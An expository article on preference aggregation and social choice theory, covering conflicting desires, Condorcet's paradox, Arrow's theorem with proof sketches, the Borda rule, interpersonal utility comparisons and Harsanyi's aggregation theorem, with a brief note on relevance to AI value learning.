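# Combining Incompatible Preferences into One Consistent Ranking

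## What it means for desires to conflict and for a ranking to be consistent

Preference aggregation combines several people's preferences into a single ranking or choice. Voters do this when they elect a candidate, and families do it when they agree on a holiday. It is difficult because people want things they cannot all have, and some want what others want to prevent. Scholars have studied the problem since the eighteenth century, now mostly under the name social choice theory. AI developers face it too, because they train their systems on the judgments of people who disagree.

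Brian Tomasik's essay *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) gives a simple example of conflicting desires. It starts with a universe of only stars and desolate planets, where nothing matters because nobody is there to care. It then adds one organism, Chris, who cares only about what he takes to be his duty to build domino towers. Tomasik suggests that in this universe there is some sense in which stacking dominoes is the right thing for Chris to do. The next addition is Dorothy, whose only goal is to prevent domino towers, so either her desire or Chris's must be frustrated.

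In his 1891 address *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life*, the philosopher William James went through almost the same steps, from a world without sentient life to one with a single thinker and then one with two. Unlike Tomasik, he also considered that the two thinkers may ignore each other, in which case their world has two sets of values and no demand for a common one. Dorothy cannot ignore Chris, because her one goal concerns what Chris does.

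Still, ranking "no tower" above "tower" is consistent, because it compares the only two options and does not contradict itself. The reverse ranking and a tie are consistent for the same reason. So even though the desires conflict completely, there are three consistent rankings. Tomasik chooses among them by supposing that Dorothy holds her belief twice as strongly as Chris holds his, which makes preventing the tower best. Much of the subject depends on whether anyone is justified in making a supposition like that.

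The example raises three questions. Which procedures turn many people's preferences into one ranking that never contradicts itself, and what is lost in doing so? Could a single impartial judge, who gives everyone's preferences equal consideration, stand in for all the people concerned? The third question concerns value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want from evidence such as their choices and judgments. What should the system learn when the people who supply the evidence want opposite things?

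### The basic terms

A desire is for one thing, such as the tower Chris wants, whereas a preference compares two things, as when Chris prefers a tower to no tower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations and distinguishes them from notions like "good" or "is desired", which apply to one item at a time.

The difference between conflicting desires and an inconsistent ranking matters even for a person living alone. James mentions people who would like to take a holiday and also get ahead with their work. These desires are incompatible, meaning that no possible state of the world satisfies both. But a person can rank the work above the holiday without contradicting herself. Rankings are useful mainly because people can't have everything they want.

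A ranking is *complete* if it compares every pair of options, allowing ties. Someone has an incomplete ranking if she cannot say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda, and does not regard the losses as equal either. A ranking is *transitive* if its comparisons carry over from pair to pair. For example, if it places tea at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as water, it also places tea at least as high as water. A *consistent ranking* is both complete and transitive, so it never goes in a circle.

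A *preference profile* lists each person's ranking of the same options. In Tomasik's example, the profile is that Chris ranks the tower above no tower and Dorothy ranks no tower above the tower. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns every admissible profile into one collective ranking or choice. Majority voting is one such rule, and "do whatever Dorothy prefers" is another.

### Three things that "consistent" can mean

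Logicians call a set of sentences consistent if all of them could be true together. Similarly, a set of desires is consistent if some state of the world could satisfy them all. Chris and Dorothy's desires are inconsistent in this sense, and no voting method can make them consistent.

A ranking is consistent if it does not go in a circle. Even one person's preferences can be circular. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap she likes. She starts with A, and a dealer offers her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. After three trades she has the stamp she started with and is thirty cents poorer. Philosophers call this the money pump, and use it to argue that rational preferences are transitive. The argument assumes that she will keep paying for swaps however much she has already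 spent, which is open to dispute. But even if the swaps were free, her ranking would not help her choose a stamp, because for each one there is another she prefers.

So desires can clash while the ranking stays in order, and a ranking can go in a circle with only one person involved.

Consistency is a stronger requirement for an aggregation rule, which must produce a consistent ranking for every profile it might have to handle. With two people and two options, this is easy. If each person must favour one option or the other, there are four possible profiles. For each profile, a rule can put the first option on top, put the second on top, or declare a tie. The counting method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives 3<sup>4</sup>, or 81, possible rules. All 81 always produce a consistent ranking, since a circle needs at least three options, so consistency gives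 Chris and Dorothy no reason to pick one over the others. Majority rule, which is one of the 81, gives them a tie.

Adding a third option can make the combined ranking inconsistent. Suppose that Chris could build a tall tower, a short tower or none, and that he likes them in that order. Dorothy would most like no tower and finds the two towers equally bad. One familiar way of handling disagreement is to treat every direct clash as a tie, and otherwise to follow whoever has a preference. (With only two people, majority voting gives the same result.) Chris prefers the tall tower to the short one and Dorothy is indifferent, so tall ranks above short. They disagree about whether each tower is better than none, so both towers tie with none. This breaks transitivity, because if tall ties with none and none ties with short, then tall should also tie with short.

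The same two people with the same preferences can produce a consistent ranking under a different rule, so the quarrel itself did not cause the inconsistency. If Dorothy decides every pair except those on which she is indifferent, and Chris decides those, the consistent ranking is none, tall, short. This rule would work for any preferences the two might have, but Dorothy would win every quarrel.

The tie rule is safe when people never rank any two options in opposite orders, a condition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "conflict free". The combined ranking then places one option at least as high as another exactly when everyone does, and if no individual ranking goes in a circle, neither does the combined one. For example, the tie rule is enough for two friends choosing a restaurant if one prefers Thai food to Indian and the other has no preference.

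How hard it is to find a rule depends on which profiles it must handle. One person can rank three options in 13 ways, counting ties, so three people can produce 13<sup>3</sup>, or 2,197, profiles. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose work founded the modern theory, required a rule to handle every possible profile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), he did so because people look for a rule before they know anyone's preferences. When they know more in advance, the rule can handle fewer profiles. For example, if several selfish people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of his own piece, the rule need not handle a preference for a smaller piece. Handling every profile is hard for groups of three or more, because majorities may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

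### What people quarrel over

Some conflicts are over scarce things. James wrote of people pursuing the same "unsharable" prizes, and observed that almost every good we can imagine competes with some other for the same bit of space and time. He also imagined a world with so many extra dimensions that these conflicts would disappear, and people could spend their money and still grow rich. In our world, there is only so much of a scarce good to divide. Increasing the supply would help, but separating people further does little good unless they want different parts, because each person's share is already a separate outcome.

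Other conflicts are over outcomes that people share, as when friends plan one trip together or a country sets one tax rate for everybody. Separate outcomes can do much to resolve these conflicts. The friends can take two trips, and the country's regions can set their own rates. James thought that moral progress consists largely in finding arrangements that let people realize their own ideals while meeting the demands of others. But some outcomes can't be divided. A river that runs past two towns is clean for both or for neither. Friends who wanted above all to travel together also gain nothing from two trips.

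Dorothy's case is different because her desire concerns how someone else lives. She wants nobody to build towers anywhere, so giving Chris his own planet would not resolve the conflict, as it would if she only wanted a view without towers. James's extra dimensions would not resolve it either. Social choice theorists describe some preferences about other people's private lives as "meddlesome", and disagree about how far a collective ranking should respect them.

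Whether hiding the planet would settle the matter depends on what it takes to frustrate a desire. Tomasik considers a guest who secretly reads a friend's private diary. The friend will never know, but she wanted the diary to stay unread. Tomasik leans, with some doubt, towards counting desires about the outside world even when the person never learns how things turned out. On that view, a secret tower wrongs Dorothy as much as one outside her window. Tomasik reports that the philosopher Peter Singer, once a prominent defender of satisfying preferences, has come to think that only consciously experienced events matter. On Singer's view, a tower that doesn't affect Dorothy's experience does her no harm, so separation can ease conflicts of this sort only if a view like his is right.

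### Order and strength

The discussion so far has used only the order in which people rank their options. Chris ranks tall first, short second and none last. The numbers 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 represent this order equally well, because all that matters is which number is larger. Economists call such information ordinal.

We can measure how strong Chris's preferences are by asking him about gambles. Suppose he can have either a short tower for certain or a lottery that gives him a tall tower with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, and he finds the two equally good when *p* is 0.8. If no tower counts as 0 and a tall tower as 1, the short tower must count as 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, numbers of this kind, called utilities, can represent them. The zero and the unit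 are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so Chris's utilities could just as well be 0, 80 and 100.

That freedom causes no problems until someone adds Chris's numbers to Dorothy's. She assigns 0 to both towers and a positive number to having no tower, but her preferences don't determine how large that number is.

| Dorothy's utility for no tower | Total for tall | Total for short | Total for none | Collective ranking |
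|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | tall, short, none |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | tall and none tied, then short |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | none, tall, short |

All three rankings are consistent because each orders the options by a sum, which rules out cycles. All three also describe Dorothy's preferences equally well. To choose one, somebody has to decide how much a gain for her counts relative to a gain for Chris, and neither person's preferences contain that information.

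Judgments of this sort are called interpersonal comparisons. The social choice entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes comparisons of level (Chris is at least as well off with a tower as Dorothy is without one) from comparisons of units (Dorothy gains twice as much from having no tower as Chris gains from having one). Tomasik compares units when he supposes that Dorothy's belief is twice as strong. He acknowledges that no objective measure supports such comparisons.

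Giving everyone the same scale, with 0 for the worst outcome and 100 for the best, does not make the strengths of their preferences comparable. Tomasik gives the example of an agent whose life holds only two possibilities, eating 62 cookies or eating 63. The extra cookie is worth 100 points to this agent, the same as the difference between a fulfilling life and days of torture followed by death for someone else. The common scale also fails to support Tomasik's own verdict about the towers. With only two options, Chris and Dorothy each have 100 points at stake, so the totals tie however strongly either of them feels.

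Willingness to pay is another possible measure of how strongly people want things, but it depends on how much money they have, so rich people's preferences would count most. Giving everyone a score of 100 for getting what they like best may also be unfair. A person content with cheap food would come out exactly as well off as someone satisfied only by caviar, and it is far from clear that a fair judge should treat them as equals.

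Comparisons between people may still be possible. Tomasik thinks it would be unreasonable to claim that a billionaire gets more from spending another five dollars on his yacht than a person out in the cold would get from putting it towards a coat, and few people would disagree. But a rough judgment about an extreme case doesn't give the exact ratio that the towers require. Arrow took the stricter view that adding one person's utility to another's makes no sense, and he allowed his aggregation rules to use only the order in which each person ranks the options.

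## Combining rankings: majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is the natural candidate for an aggregation rule that may use only the order in which people rank the options. It compares the options two at a time and ranks one above another when more people prefer it. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet found that this method can fail to produce a consistent ranking even with only three voters and three options.

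| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter's own ranking is consistent, but majority voting ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. This majority cycle is called Condorcet's paradox.

A committee in this position can still decide by voting on two of the options and then on the winner against the third, but the result will depend on the order of the votes. If the committee votes on A and B first, A wins and then loses to C. If it votes on B and C first, B wins and then loses to A. The option introduced last always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the result.

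Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every majority is large. Suppose ten options stand in a ring and ten people rank them clockwise, each starting from a different option. Then each option beats the next one clockwise by nine votes to one. With more people and options, the majorities can get arbitrarily close to unanimity. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) starts from this fact, but its main result is that every election has a set of at most six candidates such that, for each candidate outside the set, most voters prefer at least one member of the set to that candidate.

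### Dividing a fixed sum

Cycles arise easily when people compete for shares of something scarce. Suppose three people have 100 coins to divide, each wants as many as possible, and they are considering three divisions.

| Division | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Z | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Persons 2 and 3 do better under Y than under X, so Y beats X. Persons 1 and 3 do better under Z than under Y, so Z beats Y. Persons 1 and 2 do better under X than under Z, so X beats Z, and the majority ranking forms a cycle.

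Every possible division loses to some other. Somebody must have at least a few coins, and the other two will vote for a proposal to share those coins between them. Even equal shares lose to X. A person who controls the agenda can exploit this. Starting from equal shares, person 3 proposes (0, 50, 50), which persons 2 and 3 support, and then (1, 0, 99), which persons 1 and 3 support. After two majority votes, person 3 has nearly everything.

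So although a rule for selfish people dividing a pie has fewer profiles to handle, those that remain are full of cycles.

### Disagreements that cause no cycle

Completely opposed rankings don't create a majority cycle. If one person ranks the options A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, every pair ties, and a three-way tie is a consistent ranking. If a country splits into two camps with exactly opposite rankings, majority voting reproduces the ranking of the larger camp. Condorcet's voters produce a cycle even though they disagree less, since any two of them agree about one of the three pairs. Whether a cycle occurs therefore depends on the pattern of disagreement, not the amount.

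The best-known harmless pattern is *single-peaked* preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged along one line, the same for everybody, so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears choosing the temperature of their shared porridge. Papa likes it as hot as possible, Mama likes it as cold as possible, and Baby likes it warm, with hot as his second choice. On the line from cold to hot, their preferences are all single-peaked. Mama and Baby prefer warm to hot, and Papa and Baby prefer both warm and hot to cold, so the collective ranking by majority is warm, hot, cold.

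The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting always gives a consistent ranking when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. The top option is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are lined up by their favourite options.

There can be no cycle, at least when nobody is indifferent between options. Take any three options on the line and call them left, middle and right. Nobody ranks the middle one last, because whichever side a person's favourite is on, the option at the far end is worse than the middle one. Now suppose that majorities preferred right to left, left to middle, and middle to right. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so somebody prefers right to left and left to middle. That person ranks the middle option last, which is impossible. A cycle in the other direction is ruled out for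 the same reason.

In Condorcet's example, each option is somebody's last choice, so no arrangement of the options on a line will work, as Morreau observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (2025). The same is true of the three divisions of the coins, since each leaves someone with nothing.

With an even number of voters, ties can still break transitivity, as they did with Chris and Dorothy's two towers. Suppose one voter ranks the options C, A, B and the other B, C, A. Both rankings are single-peaked on the line B, C, A. A ties with B and B ties with C, but both voters prefer C to A. To fix this, the economist Hervé Moulin adds a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking, which makes the number of voters odd.

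### How often cycles occur

If each voter chooses at random among the six strict rankings of three options, all equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18 for three voters. It rises to about 8.8% for very many voters (the exact limit is 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3)). Another model treats every way of distributing the voters among the six rankings as equally likely, so a landslide is as likely as an even spread. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives the chance under that model as 1/16.

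*The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that, with random rankings, a majority cycle is most likely when three options are almost tied. Each of the three pairwise votes is then in effect a coin toss, and two of the eight possible combinations of results are cycles, so the chance of a cycle is one in four.

Real people don't rank options at random. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examined a large collection of rankings, including sports results as well as votes. In 86% of cases one option beat every other, and in another 8% some option at least tied with every other. The remaining 6% must contain a cycle, since every option loses to another. Among rankings of cities, one option beat every other in only 37% of cases and some option at least tied with every other in another 28%, leaving about a third with neither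 kind of winner.

Majority cycles are much rarer in national elections. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which respondents rated parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale, and turned the ratings into rankings. They found a majority winner in all 212 parliamentary elections and in 40 of the 41 presidential elections. The exception, Peru in 2011, also had a majority winner once they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Including cycles lower in the rankings, which do not affect the winner, they found only five cycles among 8,099 sets of three options. Earlier research had identified only two national elections that probably had a cycle, in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016.

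Barbaro and Kurella's explanation is that voters' rankings are roughly single-peaked. People tend to rate a party lower the further it is from them on the left–right scale, so few put the party in the middle last. In the Dutch election of 2017, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by only 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the Green party by 376 to 368. Even with such small margins, a slightly different sample would probably not have produced a cycle, because reversing both results would take extra respondents who ranked the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 last, and only about 5% held that ranking.

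This is good evidence about national elections, where most people judge the parties along a few familiar dimensions, but weaker evidence about a committee dividing a budget, which is more like the three people with their coins.

### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet's paradox is a defect of one rule, and another rule might avoid it. Instead of testing rules one at a time, Arrow listed the properties that a good rule should have and asked which rules have them. He proved that if there are at least three options and a finite number of people, at least two, no aggregation rule meets all five of these conditions:

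- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule gives a result for every possible preference profile.
- *Consistent ranking.* The result always compares every pair of options and never goes in a circle.
- *Pareto condition.* If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. If people change their minds about a third option, the ranking of the first two stays the same.
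- *No dictator.* There is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows on every pair and in every profile.

Any four of the conditions are compatible. For each one, there is a rule that breaks it and keeps the rest.

| Rule | The one condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Majority voting on each pair | Consistent ranking |
| The same, for an odd number of voters and single-peaked profiles only | Unrestricted domain |
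| Alphabetical order, whatever people want | Pareto condition |
| The Borda rule, which adds up points for each person's ranking | Independence |
| "Do whatever Dorothy prefers" | No dictator |

In the technical sense used here, a dictator need not have any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a conformist called Zelig on a committee of three, who always adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. Zelig is on the winning side of every majority vote, so he counts as a dictator although he only follows. But this example works only if the set of possible profiles is restricted. If every profile is possible, a dictator will in some of them disagree with everybody else and still get his way.

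### Why the theorem is true

D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, introduces the proof by checking every possible rule for three people who are never indifferent. Independence means that the ranking of each pair of options depends only on who prefers which option. D'Antoni shows that if a rule also meets the Pareto condition and never produces a cycle, it must decide every pair in the same way. When all three people agree, the Pareto condition requires that their shared preference win. Otherwise, one person disagrees with the other two, and the rule must let either that person or the other two win. Any of the three people could be the one who disagrees, so the rule has two choices in each of three cases, which gives 2<sup>3</sup>, or eight, rules to check.

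If no one wins when alone against the other two, the rule is majority voting, which produces a circle in Condorcet's example. If everyone wins when alone, it is minority rule, which reverses each result in that example and so produces a circle in the other direction. If two of the three win when alone, say persons 2 and 3, the rule goes against person 1 whenever anyone disagrees with her. Suppose person 1 ranks the options A, B, C, person 2 ranks them B, A, C, and person 3 ranks them A, C, B. The rule puts B above A and C above B, but it also puts A above C because everyone agrees on that, so the result is again a circle. Under the three remaining rules, exactly one person wins when alone, and that person is a dictator.

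D'Antoni extends the argument to any number of people by constructing, for each rule without a dictator, a profile for which the rule produces a cycle. In this sense, Arrow's theorem generalises Condorcet's paradox. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) credits Livson and Prokopenko with proving the same for preferences that include ties.

*Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) takes a different approach, which also allows ties. Suppose a rule meets every condition except perhaps the one about dictators, and choose any option, B.

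The first step is to show that if each person puts B at either the very top or the very bottom, the collective ranking must also put B at the top or the bottom. Suppose it instead placed some option A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as some option C. Now suppose everyone moves C above A while leaving B where it is. Nobody has changed how they rank A against B or B against C, so by independence those collective comparisons stay the same, and A is still at least as high as C. But everyone now prefers C to A, so the Pareto condition puts C above A, which is a contradiction.

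Next, suppose everyone puts B last, so the collective ranking does too. People then move B from the bottom of their rankings to the top, one person at a time. Once everyone has moved it, B is at the top of the collective ranking. It can never be in between, so it must jump from bottom to top when one particular person, whom we'll call Ruth, moves it.

Ruth decides every pair that does not include B. Suppose she prefers A to C. Consider a profile in which the people who moved B before her put it at the top, the people after her put it at the bottom, and Ruth ranks A above B and B above C. Everybody else may rank A and C as they please. Everyone compares A and B as they did just before Ruth moved B, when B was last in the combined ranking, so the combined ranking puts A above B. Everyone compares B and C as they did just after she moved B, when it was first, so the combined ranking puts B above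 C. It therefore puts A above C, however the others rank those two. By independence, this holds wherever people put B.

It remains to show that Ruth also decides the pairs that include B. The same argument, starting from C instead of B, shows that somebody decides between A and B. That person must be Ruth, because her move alone changed the collective ranking of A and B. Ruth therefore decides every pair, which makes her a dictator.

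In *Dictatorial profiles*, Bonifacio (2026) gives a more recent proof of Arrow's theorem and explains why the number of people must be finite. Bonifacio calls a profile dictatorial if the collective ranking matches some person's ranking and nobody with a different ranking can change it alone. Independence and the Pareto condition make every profile dictatorial. In a finite group, the same person therefore always prevails, but an infinite group need not have such a person.

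### Accepting fewer profiles or a weaker ranking

A group whose members have single-peaked preferences can use majority voting and ignore Arrow's theorem, but everyone's preferences must be single-peaked along the same line. In a survey that Brandl and Brandt cite in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences and Pairwise Utilitarianism* (2017), Michel Le Breton and John Weymark concluded that the restrictions economists usually place on preferences offer no satisfactory way around the theorem, except when the options lie on one dimension and preferences are single-peaked. Some political scientists hope that discussion can bring preferences closer to this pattern by getting people to see the issue in the same terms, and there is some evidence that it occasionally does.

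We can also keep every profile and ask less of the ranking, by requiring only strict preferences, not ties, to carry over from pair to pair. The rule that treats every direct clash as a tie then meets the other conditions, but in a country of millions almost every pair of options has supporters on both sides, so almost everything ties. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that every rule available under this weaker requirement has an oligarchy, a group whose unanimous strict preferences always prevail and any member of which can block a collective preference that goes against her own. An oligarchy that includes everyone seldom decides anything, while a smaller one decides more but leaves people out. The economist Amartya Sen concluded that some form of arbitrary power remains even if we require only that there be no cycles.

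Some writers would rather accept cycles. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow expected a group to have the kind of rationality that belongs to a person. Barbaro and Kurella mention another argument, that cycles protect minorities. Person 3 gets no coins under division X, but can break up the winning coalition by offering person 2 division Y. Without cycles, a permanent majority could leave person 3 with nothing forever. This argument is somewhat convincing, although the same instability let person 3 end up with 99 coins.

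A group may also let chance decide. In Condorcet's example, it could give each option a probability of one third. Brandl and Brandt proved that a rule that treats everyone alike can satisfy both independence and the Pareto condition if lotteries are allowed and the collective preference need not be transitive. Under some technical assumptions, the only such rule is the one that selects what are called maximal lotteries. They assume that a person prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give her the better outcome. If people instead compare lotteries by von Neumann-Morgenstern expected utility, and there are at least four options, no rule that treats everyone alike can satisfy both conditions.

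### Dropping independence: the Borda rule

Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed giving each option one point for every option it beats in each person's ranking and adding up the points. Because the totals are numbers, the resulting ranking can never contain a cycle. But the rule violates independence, as an example with five voters shows. Three of them rank the options A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

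| Option | Points from the three voters | Points from the two voters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| C | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

B wins by 7 points to 6, even though a majority ranks A first. If C drops out, A beats B by 3 points to 2. C's presence therefore changes the winner, although C could not have won because all five voters prefer B to it.

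A defender of the Borda rule can reply that C's position is evidence of how strongly the voters prefer A or B. The two voters rank C between B and A, which may mean that they prefer B to A by a wide margin, whereas the other three rank A and B next to each other. Barbaro and Kurella interpret a similar example in this way. But the inference is unreliable, because the two voters may find all three options nearly equal, and the other three may think B is a disaster and C only slightly worse.

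The two voters may also be lying about their preferences. Suppose they really rank the options B, A, C. If they vote honestly, A gets 8 points and B gets 7. If they move A to the bottom, they produce the table above, and B wins. When critics raised this problem, Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was meant for honest people. The political scientist Iain McLean defends independence by arguing that voting rules without it are grossly open to manipulation.

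Other scholars think that independence is too strict. In the 2000 American presidential election, it would have required the collective ranking of Bush and Gore to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader. The political theorist Gerry Mackie points out that Nader was on the ballot and was hardly irrelevant in the ordinary sense. The economist Marc Fleurbaey argues that fairness can depend on options that nobody is proposing. Suppose Ann has ten apples and two oranges, while Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. To tell whether either envies the other, we have to know how they would feel about swapping baskets, even if no swap is on offer. Under independence, a rule cannot use that information when it compares this division with another.

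Independence matters less for someone who wants a ranking only for the preferences people actually have, because it compares the results for different profiles. The economist Ian Little saw no reason why a new set of tastes should produce a ranking that resembles the old one in any particular way. There are also impossibility theorems for single profiles, but they assume instead that the collective ranking must treat two pairs of options alike if people's preferences follow the same pattern in both. This rules out considering who is rich and who is poor, except so far as it shows up in people's preferences.

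A compromise is to relax independence only where majority preferences form a cycle. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) lets the collective verdict on two options differ between two elections in which every voter ranks the pair the same way, but only if the second election has new or stronger majority cycles involving the pair. In each cycle, the corresponding method discards the victory with the smallest margin. If A beats B by five votes, B beats C by three and C beats A by one, it discards C's victory over A and leaves A undefeated. In Condorcet's original example all the margins are equal, so the method discards all three victories and can't choose between the options.

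Giving up independence leaves many rules to choose from, and the choice can matter a good deal. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandt 2019) gives an example with fourteen voters and five options.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | A, C, B, D, E |
| 4 | E, B, C, D, A |
| 3 | D, C, B, E, A |
| 2 | B, D, E, C, A |

Counting only first choices elects A, and a runoff between the two leaders elects E. Repeatedly eliminating the option with the fewest first choices elects D. The Borda rule elects B. C beats each of the others in a pairwise majority vote, so it wins under any rule that always elects such an option. In practice, the rules often disagree less. In Barbaro and Kurella's elections, 93.4% of the Borda winners also beat every other option in pairwise majority votes.

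### Using more than the order

The remaining way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to give the rule more information, such as how one person's utility compares with another's. Economists had largely stopped making such comparisons by the time Arrow wrote. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, traces this to the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins persuaded many of them that the comparisons had no scientific basis. Sen notes that without them, people's utility rankings work much like votes.

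Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still holds when the rule takes into account how strongly each person feels, if those strengths cannot be compared between people. Suppose each person gives every option a utility, but each person's zero and unit are arbitrary, so the result must stay the same when somebody changes scale. Under independence, the rule can use only two numbers per person when it ranks two options. A change of scale can turn any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, 0 and 1 can become 0 and 100, or 37 and 38. So the rule can use only the order of the two numbers, and Arrow's theorem applies.

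Grades can carry more information than a ranking without measuring strength of preference. Suppose an odd number of voters grade each option excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and the rule ranks the options by their median grade. This rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, because the median grade of one option does not depend on the grades of any other. Late in life Arrow acknowledged that his theorem had left out this possibility. But the method requires voters to mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards can differ without limit, their grades carry no more information than their rankings, and an impossibility result much like Arrow's applies.

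If we can compare how well off different people are, we can also rank outcomes by adding up utilities or by how well off the worst-off person is. Adding up utilities requires comparing the size of one person's gain with another's. Ranking by the worst-off person, the idea behind the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, requires comparing levels. For the three people with 100 coins, assuming that equally many coins leave them equally well off, this second method puts equal shares first and X, Y and Z in a tie at the bottom. The ranking has no cycle, so no sequence of proposals can lead away from equal shares. But if person 3 is ill and needs more coins than the others to be as well off, equal shares no longer come first. Somebody has to judge how many more coins person 3 needs, because the three people's rankings of the divisions don't show this.

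## Adding up strengths of preference: Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that if people and the group they form all have rational preferences between gambles, and the group respects unanimity, then the group must rank its options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. These are the utilities that von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from a person's preferences between gambles.

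### Utility from gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern impose four conditions on a person's preferences. The first two are that she can compare any two gambles and that her comparisons are transitive. The third is that if she prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same chance of a third gamble into both doesn't change her preference. Economists call this condition independence, but it is unrelated to Arrow's independence condition. The fourth is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble with a chance of each of A and C is better than B and another is worse, so no outcome is infinitely good or bad.

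Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use fruit to explain how preferences between gambles yield numerical utilities. Suppose Ann likes bananas most and coconuts least. To her, an apple is exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, and a strawberry is as good as one with a 20% chance of a banana and an 80% chance of a coconut. If a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0, the apple has utility 0.6 and the strawberry 0.2. A coin toss between an apple and a strawberry is as good to her as a coin toss between the two matching gambles, which gives her a 40% chance of a banana (half of 60% plus half of 20%). The coin toss between the fruits therefore has utility 0.4, the average of their utilities. In general, the utility of a gamble is its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied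 by its probability.

As with Chris's utilities, the zero and the unit of Ann's scale are arbitrary, but her preferences between gambles determine the rest. Cubing her numbers would keep the fruits in the same order, but the value of the coin toss would no longer be the average of the values of its outcomes.

### The theorem and why it is true

Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

- *Rational individuals.* Each person's preferences between gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
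- *A rational collective ranking.* The group's ranking of the same gambles meets them too.
- *Pareto condition.* If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, they tie in the collective ranking. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the first ranks higher.

The last premise is a little stronger than Arrow's version, which applies only when everyone has a strict preference. Together the premises imply that the collective ranking orders gambles by a weighted sum of people's utilities, with a positive weight for each person. Harsanyi's core result used only the part of the Pareto condition about indifference. That part alone allows negative weights, so the group could count someone's satisfaction as bad.

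Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof can be illustrated with just two people, Ann and Ben. Like Ann, Ben likes bananas most and coconuts least, and he values a strawberry at 0.5. We want to find the collective value of giving Ann an apple and Ben a strawberry.

Let the collective scale run from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. Let *w* be the value on this scale of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Ben, and let *v* be the value of the reverse. Suppose Ben gets a coconut whatever happens. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana, and Ben doesn't care which she gets. By the Pareto condition, the group is indifferent too, so an apple for Ann and a coconut for Ben is worth 0.6*w*. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Ben is worth 0.5*v*.

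Now suppose there are two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann her apple and Ben his strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Ben a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Ben his strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so Ann and Ben are both indifferent and the two tosses tie. Half the value of apple and strawberry together must therefore equal half of 0.6*w* plus half of 0.5*v*. Doubling both sides shows that apple and strawberry together are worth 0.6*w* + 0.5*v*, which is Ann's utility times one weight plus Ben's utility times another.

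This proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can be paired with any fruit for Ben. Chris and Dorothy's outcomes don't meet this assumption, because if one of them gets a tower, so does the other. Other proofs don't need the assumption, but without it, more than one set of weights may fit the same collective ranking.

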